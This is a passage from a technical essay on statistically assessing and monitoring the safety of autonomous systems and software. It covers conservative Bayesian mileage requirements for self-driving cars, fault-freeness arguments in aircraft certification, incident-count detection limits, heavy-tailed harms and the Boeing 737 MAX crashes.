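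If the car then drives n miles without a death, the worst prior has just two possible rates. With probability θ, the car only just meets the goal, at a rate ε. Otherwise, it is only just worse than the limit p that the assessor wants to establish. This is the worst case because a much more dangerous car would probably have revealed itself, while a car barely over the limit is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. The posterior confidence that the rate is at most p is then

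confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

miles needed = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues used the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the limit. They found that the car needs to drive 69 million miles without a death if θ is 90%, and 476 million if θ is 10%, compared with the classical figure of 275 million. The other figures below come from the same method.

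| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 144 million | 1.6 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 95% | 0 | 1.5 billion |
| Classical bound, no prior | 275 million | 435 million |

The reduction is similar for the hypothetical service. An operator who is 90% sure that the service's incident rate is at most a tenth of the limit needs 830,000 incident-free hours instead of three million.

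The stated beliefs also limit what the method can conclude. If the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal, no amount of incident-free driving can establish that the car is better than the goal. Establishing a limit only slightly above the goal takes far more miles than the classical bound, because p − ε is then very small.

#### What one death does

A single death eliminates the reduction in miles needed. At 90% prior confidence, the distance needed rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical distance rises by only 60%. The distance now depends little on prior confidence in the goal and heavily on the assumed floor of 1 in 10^15 miles. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal is so safe that a death should almost never happen, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. If the assessor had put the floor at 1 in 10^12 miles,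 920 million miles would be enough.

Zhao and colleagues also asked how far a fleet with 43 deaths must have driven to show that its death rate is at least 20% below the human rate. The conservative method requires 79 billion miles, which they compared with about 5 billion from the RAND report. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because RAND's figure supports only the weaker claim that the fleet is better than human drivers. For the 20% claim, a flat prior requires 6.4 billion miles, which is still only about a twelfth of the conservative method's requirement.

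They defended the extra miles as serving public safety. But the size of the increase seems to come largely from the floor, which an assessor might have chosen without much thought. For a system expected to have occasional incidents, such as the service, the floor needs as much justification as the confidence in the goal.

The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit is generally different from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues showed that using one in place of the other makes the answer too optimistic, so an assessor cannot reuse one pessimistic prior for every question.

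### Software that may have no faults

An assessor may have reason to believe that a program has no fault that could cause a particular kind of accident. This is different from believing that its failure rate is low, because a program without such a fault will never cause that kind of accident, however long it runs. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this distinction to explain how aircraft certification might work.

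Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. That can mean 100 million to a billion flights, and flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Most of the work that supports certification consists of examining requirements, designs and code, which reveals nothing directly about how often the software will fail. Rushby and his co-authors suggested that its purpose is to raise the probability that the software has no relevant faults. If this probability is P, and a faulty program would fail on each flight with probability f, then

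chance of surviving n flights = P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n

The result never falls below P, however large n becomes. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore predict at least a 99% chance that the whole fleet will never have such a failure, which no feasible number of test flights could show.

The second term covers the case in which the assessor is wrong. It shrinks as flights accumulate, at a rate that depends on the unknown f. Past flights without failures make high values of f unlikely, and a worst-case prior for f then gives a minimum chance of surviving a given number of future flights. Rushby and colleagues found that this minimum is well above P when P is above 0.9 and past flights make up at least a tenth of the total.

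They offered the theory as a hypothesis to test. One proposed experiment was to ask certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given set of objectives might ever fail because of a flawed requirement. Another was to count the certified programs that had been used without ever failing.

The argument could apply to one type of incident that should never happen, but not to the service's incidents as a whole, because the expected rate in its safety case is one per million hours. For that type, the first incident traced to the software would prove that the program has a fault, because a fault-free program cannot fail. Prior knowledge would then make detection much quicker, though the harm would already have occurred.

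### Staged deployment

An aircraft type's past flights are few compared with the flights in its whole service life, but they may be many compared with those in the next six months. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggested that certification initially needs to justify only a short period of flying with a small fleet. If that period passes safely, it becomes evidence for a longer period with more aircraft. They called this "bootstrapping".

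The table covers the case where the assessor knows only the probability that the software is fault-free and how long it has run without failure. It gives the highest possible chance of at least one failure in the next stage, calculated with the worst-case prior.

| Length of next stage, relative to past clean operation | If 90% sure the software is fault-free | If 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% | 0.04% |
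| One third | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Nine times | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 1% |

After 1,000 test flights without a failure, an assessor with 90% confidence could allow another 1,000 with at most a 2.6% chance of a failure. To keep the chance below 1% in each new stage of operation, the stage could be at most about 29% as long as all previous operation. Increasing total operation from 100,000 to 10 million hours would then take 18 stages.

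Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method for introducing a new type of system, with self-driving cars as their main example. They wanted to keep the risk of accidents acceptable in each early phase, and to use safe operation to justify extending the system's use. Their method accepts a more moderate kind of confidence than RAND's. The developer has to show that an accident is sufficiently unlikely during the next phase, rather than prove that the car is as safe as a good human driver over its lifetime.

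Staging helps because the developer can stop after the first failure, when fewer copies are in use. A developer who would carry on anyway gains little from it. Staging does not change the initial chance of a fault, so a 10% chance of one that will eventually cause an accident is still 10% at the start, whether the fleet grows slowly or all at once.

Strigini (2025) illustrated the initial risk in workshop slides. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong.

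In this example, 1,000 flights without an accident would reduce the risk to about 1.5 in 10 million, since a model that crashes once in 100 flights would almost certainly have crashed by then. But this relies on knowing the accident rate of the bad models. If that rate could be anything, the worst-case risk after 1,000 safe flights is about 4 in 100,000, more than 200 times higher. Halving it would then take about twice as many safe flights.

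### The objection that the prior does the work

A fair criticism of conservative Bayesian inference is that most of the reduction in exposure comes from the assessor's prior confidence. In the self-driving example, lowering that confidence from 90% to 80% doubles the miles needed. At 95%, the assessor needs no miles, because they already have the confidence that the test was supposed to provide.

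Doing without a prior is not clearly more neutral, however. For a record without deaths, the classical calculation and a flat prior require the same number of miles, to within one mile. Someone who rejects all priors therefore gets practically the same answer as someone who considers a death every second mile just as likely as one death in a billion miles. Zhao and colleagues defended their method by arguing that priors chosen for mathematical convenience contain unjustified assumptions, whereas theirs uses only beliefs that the assessor has stated and can be asked to justify. If the evidence does not support the desired conclusion, the calculation shows how far short it falls.

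This is a good answer to the complaint that Bayesian methods rely on hidden assumptions, but it does not show that the stated beliefs are true. The method guarantees only that the conclusion is no more optimistic than those beliefs and the statistical model allow. Zhao and colleagues suggested basing prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved to be free of safety faults. By the same reasoning as for clean records, it takes 29 such systems, all free of safety faults, to show with 95% confidence that this fraction is at least 90%, and 299 to show that it is at least 99%. Few developers of new technology have that many comparable systems to draw on, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that more work was needed on how to support sufficiently strong beliefs.

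Experts can also be badly wrong about systems they have assessed with great care. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) gave the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

Recent work from the conservative school has also found a problem with coarse failure data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

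An operator trying to detect a rise can largely avoid the objection by using prior confidence only to decide how far to extend the service, not to set the alarm. For example, the detection delay of a CUSUM chart does not depend on how confident the operator was at the start.

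## What happens when one count mixes many causes, versions and conditions?

A count of all incidents is slow to reveal that one assumption has failed, because incidents with other causes dilute the change. If one cause accounts for a share f of incidents and becomes k times as frequent, the rate ratio for the total is only

rate ratio = 1 + f(k − 1)

Suppose 5% of the hypothetical service's incidents come from lost network connections. If these incidents become ten times as frequent, the total rises by 45%. By the formula for a fixed-exposure test, detecting that rise takes a baseline count of about 37 incidents of all kinds, or 37 million hours. An operator who counts only incidents from lost connections needs about six million hours.

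The table compares the two approaches at a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power. Its first row is the late-answer example, in which late answers account for half of the incidents.

| Share of incidents from the cause | Change in the cause | Rise in the total | Exposure needed, all incidents | Exposure needed, this cause only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doubles | 50% | 31 million hours (8 years) | 18 million hours (4½ years) |
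| 5% | Rises tenfold | 45% | 37 million hours (9 years) | 6 million hours (1½ years) |
| 5% | Doubles | 5% | 2,500 million hours (630 years) | 180 million hours (45 years) |

Separate counting helps most with rare causes. When a rare cause's share of the total halves, the exposure needed to detect a doubling of that cause roughly quadruples with the total count but only doubles with a separate count. Even so, 45 years is too long to wait, so separate counting is not enough for an operator who needs to detect a modest rise in a rare cause.

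### The price of splitting the count

An operator who tests many causes has many chances of a false alarm. In one year of the service, a cause with a 5% share should produce 0.2 incidents, and the chance of two or more is 1.8%. With 20 such causes, the chance that at least one produces two or more is 30%. An investigator who decides to test a cause only after noticing two similar incidents has the same problem, because any of the other 19 causes could have prompted a test in the same way.

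The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the tests. With 20 causes, each test gets 0.25% instead of 5%. Detecting a tenfold rise in one cause then takes about 11 million hours instead of six million, which is still far fewer than 37 million. Detecting a doubling takes about 370 million hours instead of 180 million.

Separate counts are also a poor way to detect a change that affects every cause at once, such as a general decline in maintenance. If the rates of all 20 causes double, the rise shows in the total after nine million hours, long before it is likely to show in the count for any single cause. It therefore seems best to keep the total and add separate counts for a few causes that the safety case depends on. If the operator reserves half of the 5% for the total, detecting a general doubling takes about 11 million hours instead of nine million.

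The operator also has to assign each incident to the right cause. Suppose investigators recognise every incident caused by a lost connection but wrongly put 5% of all other incidents in the same category. The category then contains almost as many wrong entries as right ones, and the exposure needed to detect a doubling in lost-connection incidents rises from 180 million to about 300 million hours. It is worse if investigators used to make no such errors and a new team starts making them, because the category's count then nearly doubles although the service is as safe as before.

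### When conditions differ

Exposure can be as mixed as incidents. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines how an insurer could price cover for self-driving cars in a new city. It uses data on 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four American cities between June 2025 and April 2026.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
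|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.59 |

If Waymo had driven half of its Phoenix miles in Austin instead, its overall rate would have been 7.05 crashes per million miles, which is 26% higher, even with no change in either city's rate. A pooled rate is also a bad guide to a city outside the pool. The three cities other than Phoenix together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, but it had 134.

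The city crash rates are less certain than the crash counts suggest, because the miles are estimated. Waymo does not publish miles for this exact period, so Jang divided the total according to each city's share of all miles up to December 2025. A city whose fleet had recently grown quickly would have more miles than estimated and a lower crash rate. But only a very large error in the miles could explain the gap between Phoenix and the other cities.

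Splitting the data by city, software version and quarter soon leaves too few crashes in each group to compare. Four cities, three versions and five quarters make 60 combinations, with an average of 11 crashes each. As a compromise, Jang's statistical model gives each city its own rate but pulls the estimates for sparse combinations towards the average.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objected to using one accident rate for all miles. In his invented examples, driving without any accidents can raise the predicted accident rate, because the record contains information about conditions as well as accidents.

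Suppose the service has 0.5 incidents per million hours in easy conditions and 5.5 in hard ones. Its developers expected 10% of hours to be hard, which would give the baseline rate of one incident per million hours. In its first month, the service has no incidents, but 30% of its hours are hard. If that share continues, the average rate will be two per million. The month without incidents is only weak evidence against this higher rate, because the chance of such a month would still be 51%.

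The operator can allow for the new mix by multiplying the hours in each condition by the baseline rate for that condition and adding the results. A test against this adjusted baseline count signals only when the service has become less safe within some condition. But users still face twice the risk stated in the safety case, so the operator should also monitor the mix itself. Monitoring the mix is much easier, because every hour of operation supplies data, whether or not there is an incident.

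### A clean record under a new operational profile

A change in the mix also affects the upper bound calculated from a record without failures. IEC 61508 assumes that test demands have the same distribution as demands in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how much of the evidence still applies when the two distributions differ.

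They divide demands into classes, such as the different plant faults to which a reactor protection system must respond. The tests contain n₁ demands from the first class, n₂ from the second, and so on, all without failure. In the worst case, all of the system's failures fall in the class whose share of demands has grown most relative to its share of the tests. If p is a class's share of demands in the new profile, the 95% bound is

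failure probability ≤ 3 × (largest value of p/n among the classes)

If the profile has not changed, p/n is the same for every class and the formula reduces to the rule of three. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of any class's new share to its old share.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure probability. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, come from one rare class. If that class grows 51-fold, to 10.2% of demands, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as about 59 tests would. The bound rises to 5.1%, or 4.0% by an exact calculation, because six passes cannot rule out a 39% failure probability within the class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives a bound of only 0.2% for the same case, which is far too optimistic.

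A few extra tests can prevent most of this increase. With 300 more tests of the rare class, the bound under the new profile is 0.0022. With 300 more tests of each of the five classes, the bound stays at 0.001 as long as no class grows by more than ten percentage points, so the developer does not have to know in advance which class will grow.

Bishop and Povyakalo also give a version for continuous operation. Suppose the service has run for three million hours without an incident, and 1% of those hours were at night. If night hours grow to 5%, the upper bound on the incident rate rises from one to five per million hours, as if the service had run for only 600,000 hours. To calculate this, the operator needs to log exposure in each class as well as incidents. If a class is new, past operation gives no bound on the incident rate within it.

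### What an update does to old exposure

A software update can change the incident rate everywhere at once. Jang describes each release of a self-driving system as a discontinuous change in the risk that the insurer covers. If the service were updated every week and no evidence about the incident rate carried over from one version to the next, the operator would have about 77,000 hours per version. A week without incidents would then give an upper bound of 39 incidents per million hours.

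Pooling the versions produces enough hours, but it gives only their average rate. If one weekly version has ten times the baseline rate, the expected count for the quarter rises from 1 to 1.7. The bad version has a 46% chance of causing no incident before the next one replaces it. Waymo's public safety record also pools many releases.

Hours logged before an update still provide the baseline for testing whether the incident rate has risen, although they are weaker evidence about the current rate. To use them to claim that the new version meets a limit, the operator needs an assumption about how the two versions' incident rates are related.

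One such assumption is that the update has not made the system worse. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) discusses such claims, which certifiers know by names such as "proven-in-use" and "globally-at-least-equivalent". The simplest calculation adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. An operator who is 95% sure that the old version met the limit, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. More operation before the update cannot raise this figure above 90%, because it does not reduce the 10% doubt about the update.

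Another possible assumption is that the software may have no relevant faults. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) used prior confidence that the software has no faults to connect operation before and after a change. This is most useful just after the change, when there is little new operating experience.

The operator can also measure how much the update changed the software's behavior. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes running the old and new versions on the same random inputs and checking by hand only the cases where they behave differently. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the two differ, so its failure probability is at most the old version's failure probability plus the probability that the two differ.

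Suppose a protection system's failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence, and its updated version gives identical results on 46,000 random demands. The 99% bound on the probability that the two versions differ is then 1 in 10,000, so the new version's failure probability is at most 1.1 in 1,000, with at least 98% confidence. A computer can compare the outputs without anyone deciding which are correct, so 46,000 comparisons may take little effort. The method suits small repairs, because an update meant to change most outputs would leave almost all of them to check by hand.

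### Clusters and other excess variation

Incidents that cause or accompany one another provide less information than the same number of independent incidents. If each faulty update to the service causes exactly three incidents, nine incidents represent only three independent events. The variance of the count is then three times its mean, rather than equal to it as in the Poisson model. Detecting a doubling takes 27 million hours instead of 9 million, because the operator still needs to see the same number of independent events.

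An operator who overlooks the clusters will also get too many false alarms. The one-year test for the service raises an alarm at nine incidents and has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If incidents come in threes at the same average rate, three faulty updates will trigger the alarm, and the chance of a false one rises to 15%. Counting each cluster once fixes this, but the operator should also record its size. Otherwise, the count wouldn't show that safety had worsened if faulty updates were no more common but each caused ten incidents before someone withdrew it.

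Incidents can also vary too much because conditions change from one period to the next, even if no incident affects another. Analysts often describe this with the negative binomial distribution, which treats the rate in each period as a random draw from a gamma distribution. If m is the average count and s is the shape of the gamma distribution, then

variance = m + m²/s

The first term is the ordinary Poisson variance, and the second comes from the changing rate. Suppose the service averages four incidents a year, but its underlying rate varies between years with a standard deviation of half its mean. The shape is then 4 and the variance is 8, twice the Poisson value. The false-alarm probability of the one-year test rises to 7%. To bring it back below 5%, the operator has to raise the alarm count to ten, which reduces the power to detect a doubling from 41% to 32%.

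A larger fleet does not solve this problem if good and bad years affect all of it alike. With ten times as many hours, the service would average 40 incidents a year. The Poisson model gives a standard deviation of 6, but the changing rate raises it to 21, still about half the average. Distinguishing a lasting rise from ordinary variation requires more years of data or a measurement of whatever makes some years worse.

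Excess variation is easy to detect when incidents are common. In Jang's data, the city counts vary about 38 times as much as the Poisson model would predict if every city had the same rate. But when incidents are rare, the operator may be unable to tell whether the variation is excessive. After five years, the service has only 20 quarterly counts, averaging one each. Even if the Poisson model is correct, the variance of those counts will exceed their mean by about 60% or more one time in 20. So the operator can't rule out excess variation just because the counts don't show it.

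### Doubting that failures are independent

A record with no failures contains no clusters to examine, so the assessor has to decide how much to trust the assumption of independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces that assumption with a degree of doubt about it.

They used a model with two unknown numbers, the overall probability x that a run fails and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. If λ is 1, every run has the same result as the first, so a system with a 10% failure probability has a 90% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

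The assessor states a probability for each kind of dependence, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the worst prior consistent with those probabilities. In one example, the assessor gives positive and negative dependence a 5% chance each. As successful tests accumulate, confidence that the system meets its target rises at first but eventually falls towards zero.

The decline follows from comparing two explanations of the clean record. A good system with independent runs and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing a million. The bad system with perfectly dependent runs has a 90% chance of passing either number. A long enough clean record will therefore make the bad system the more probable explanation, however small its prior probability.

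Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure probability. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a system has a target failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and passes 100,000 tests. The 99% bound is 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor sees a 0.35% chance that they are positively dependent, the bound is 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

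This result depends on assuming that even a good system will sometimes fail. If the program might have no faults, confidence does not collapse, because a fault-free program is at least as likely as any bad system to produce a clean record. Confidence may still stop short of the target. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70% sure that the program is fault-free and gives a 5% chance to positive dependence can never become more than about 93% confident, however long the record.

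A few failures can help, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out the extreme case in which every run has the same result. Later successes can then raise confidence towards certainty again. Consecutive failures require more later successes than isolated failures do.

A real system is unlikely to repeat its first result forever, but this extreme case reasonably approximates some ordinary problems, such as a set of tests that are all too easy or a checking program that never detects failures. If the service's incident reports go to a mailbox nobody reads, its record will stay clean however long it runs. The operator could discover this in a day by submitting a test report. The model is less suitable for seasonal patterns or software updates, because it links each run only to the one before and keeps the overall failure probability constant.

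### Logs that omit the type of failure

A log may record every failure and still omit something the assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad give a numerical example of this for the self-driving monitor, which can intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger. The assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and assumes that neither type of error can be rarer than 1 in 10^15.

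After the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor is 95% confident in a certain bound on its error rate. Then the monitor fails once. If the log records the type of error, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore that confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the same method gives about 10 billion, a thousand times fewer. When there are no failures, the method gives the same result with either log.

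The less informative log produces the more favourable result because it does not show which kind of error occurred. A monitor could meet its target while making almost all of its errors by intervening unnecessarily. If such a monitor should almost never miss a danger, one missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor being assessed is not that good. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred cannot use this evidence, so the calculation treats it like any other failure.

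The factor of a thousand depends heavily on the assumed minimum for each type of error. If the assessor assumes a minimum only for the two types together, no number of further successes restores the lost confidence. These figures are therefore more useful as a warning about the method than as estimates for a real car. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with an incomplete log repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest resulting confidence.

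A better log avoids that penalty, but the type of failure is not always visible. If the monitor makes the car brake and no incident follows, analysts can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. They have to use the recorded data to simulate what the car and everyone around it would have done without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

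## Why do catastrophic failures defeat incident counts?

Incident counts don't work for catastrophic failures, for four reasons. These failures are too rare to observe in any feasible amount of operation. The count rises only after the harm has happened. The next catastrophe may be of a kind nobody has seen. And a few events can account for most of the harm, especially when many copies of a system fail together.

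### Rates too low to observe

Engineers often require life-critical software, such as an airliner's flight controls, to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would wait to see such a system fail. If the flight lasts ten hours, failures are ten billion hours apart on average. The average wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

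Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a Bayesian starting point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer with no prior information has watched a system run for t hours without a failure. Under a flat prior for the failure rate, the chance that it runs for another s hours without one is

chance of surviving s more hours = t/(t + s)

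When s equals t, this probability is one half. An observer can give a system even odds of surviving a billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy 114,000 years. Littlewood therefore wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Developers save little testing time by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement, because the last faults to be repaired are almost as rare as the failures that the target allows. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a trend line and assumed that it would hold indefinitely. For a system that handles ten inputs a second,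 the target was about three failures in a million billion inputs, which the line reached after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Quantifying software reliability through testing is impossible only for some combinations of reliability target and operating speed. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's calculation. Flight controls handle at least ten inputs a second, so testers cannot speed up their operation in this way. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

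### The catastrophes that come before the alarm

More exposure would not make incident counts an acceptable way to monitor catastrophes, because the fixed-exposure test needs about 18 incidents to detect a doubling, however low the baseline rate is. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. If the rate doubled from that limit, 18 such events would take about 90 million years to occur and would kill at least 18,000 people.

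Detecting a larger rise takes fewer incidents, and a hundredfold rise takes only one or two. But a test that relies only on the incident count can't detect a rise before the first incident, so it is always too late for an event that must never happen.

In practice the count rarely reaches 18, because people intervene first. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, noted that a fatal failure in testing would require a redesign, which could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. Intervening is clearly right, but it means that each version of a dangerous system will have perhaps one or two catastrophes on record, too few to measure how often they occur.

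### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Some of the risk comes from failures that have not happened yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate how much, which Good published in 1953. If an observer has recorded N events and n₁ of their kinds have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

Suppose the hypothetical service has had 20 incidents in five years. Late answers caused ten, software crashes three and misread requests two, while the other five each had a cause that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will have a new cause is 5/20, or one in four.

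Each of the 20 incidents can be treated as if it were the latest. It would then have been of a new kind if none of the other 19 had the same cause, which is true of five of the 20.

Dividing the number of causes by exposure instead of by events gives the rate of incidents from unseen causes. Five causes in 20 million hours give a rate of 0.25 incidents per million hours, with a standard error of about 0.13. A quarter of the service's risk would then come from causes that do not appear in its incident record.

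The estimate breaks down for catastrophes because it needs a record of them. It is undefined before the first catastrophe and always 100% when there has been only one. An operator could apply it to ordinary incidents, but it would not show whether an unseen cause would do ordinary damage or kill thousands. It also depends on how finely investigators sort the causes. The estimate is zero if they put all 20 incidents under "software" and 100% if they treat every incident as unique.

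Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) argues that if most of the risk from self-driving cars comes from a very large number of hazards, each very rare, developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. The table applies this argument to two invented versions of the service, both with the baseline rate of one incident per million hours. In both, the operator repairs each hazard perfectly the first time it causes an incident.

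| | 10 hazards | 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Each hazard causes an incident once in | 10 million hours | 10 billion hours |
| Hazards found and repaired in 5 years, on average | 8.6 | 20 |
| Incidents per million hours after 5 years | 0.14 | 0.998 |

With ten hazards, five years of repairs remove most of the risk. With 10,000, the operator repairs more hazards in the same five years, but the service is hardly any safer. Removing 90% of the risk would then take almost 5,800 years and about 9,000 incidents.

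Counting incidents separately by cause helps when a known cause becomes more frequent, but it is of little use in the second version, because nearly every cause has either no incidents or one. If a change in the surroundings made 500 of the 10,000 hazards three times as frequent, the total rate would rise by 10%, and the operator would see a few more incidents that seemed unrelated.

### A few events can cause most of the harm

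An incident count gives every incident the same weight, although some do far more harm than others. Air accidents killed 59 people in 2017 and 561 in 2018, according to a briefing by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019). KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported that a single crash in Indonesia caused just over a third of the deaths on passenger flights in 2018. Deaths in the same crash are not independent events, so an analyst who treated them as independent would have wrongly called the increase conclusive.

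Suppose 999 out of 1,000 of the service's incidents injure one person each, and the remaining one injures 10,000. The average is 11 injuries per incident, and the large incidents cause 91% of all injuries. There is a 98% chance that an operator's first 20 incidents include no large one, in which case the operator would estimate the average at one injury. If large incidents became twice as frequent, expected injuries would rise by 91% but the incident count would rise by only 0.1%.

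Statisticians often describe such cases with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of very large losses falls slowly with their size. In the simplest version, the Pareto distribution, the smallest loss is 1 and

chance that the loss exceeds x = x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the worst fraction q of events causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm. For α = 2, the worst 1% of events cause 10% of the harm, and for α = 1.1 they cause 66%. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average harm per event is infinite, and the observed average tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

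Counting severe incidents separately removes the need to weight them against minor ones, but detecting a change in their rate again requires too much exposure. The service's large incidents happen once in a billion hours, so detecting a doubling in their rate would take about 2,250 years.

### Copies that fail together

Fleet hours accumulate quickly because many copies run at once, but the copies usually share software, suppliers and surroundings. As with the leap-year program, a fleet can run for millions of hours without an incident and then fail on a single day. The shared trigger could also be a solar storm, a corrupted map or an attack that works on every copy.

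The service runs one million hours a quarter, which takes about 460 copies running continuously. Suppose an event that makes every copy fail happens on average once in ten years. Each copy then fails from this cause about once in 88,000 hours, or 11 times per million hours. After three million hours over nine months without an incident, the operator would put the upper bound at one incident per million hours. Yet the event has a 93% chance of not happening in nine months, and the operator has only nine months of evidence about this kind of failure, however many copies were running.

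The same problem affects designs that rely on backups. If two separately written programs each fail on one demand in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 100 million. If 1% of each program's failures also affect the other, both fail on about one in a million. Confirming the one-in-100-million rate from a clean record takes 300 million demands, as many as testing the combined system directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the theoretical arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

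### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the limits of incident counts. The plane entered service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

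The number of flights before each crash is uncertain. Statista's *Number of commercial jet fatal hull loss accidents worldwide* counts fewer than one million MAX departures up to 2020. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives a roughly consistent estimate, from unofficial data, of two catastrophic accidents per million flights. FlightGlobal reported 231 aircraft in service before the first crash, and the fleet had reached 387 by the second. If the fleet grew steadily, about 60% of its flights came before the first crash, which means at most 600,000 flights before that crash and at most 400,000 between the two. At five flights a day per aircraft, both figures would be about half as large.

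#### What a count could have shown

Whether one crash in 600,000 flights is surprising depends on the baseline. The FAA (2019), the US aviation regulator, gave one possible baseline in congressional testimony, reporting a single passenger death on US airlines in over 90 million flights. That is a demanding standard for an aircraft flown worldwide, so the table also includes two higher rates. The table uses the larger estimates of the number of flights, which make the crashes look less surprising.

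| Assumed baseline for fatal accidents | Chance of at least one in 600,000 flights | Chance of at least two in 1 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 million flights | 0.7% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 10 million flights | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2 million flights | 26% | 9% |

After the first crash, analysts could reasonably have disagreed about whether the MAX was less safe than other aircraft, and a regulator who watches dozens of aircraft types will sometimes see an early crash by bad luck. After the second crash, the count was strong evidence that it was less safe, unless the baseline crash rate was very high, but by then 346 people on board had died.

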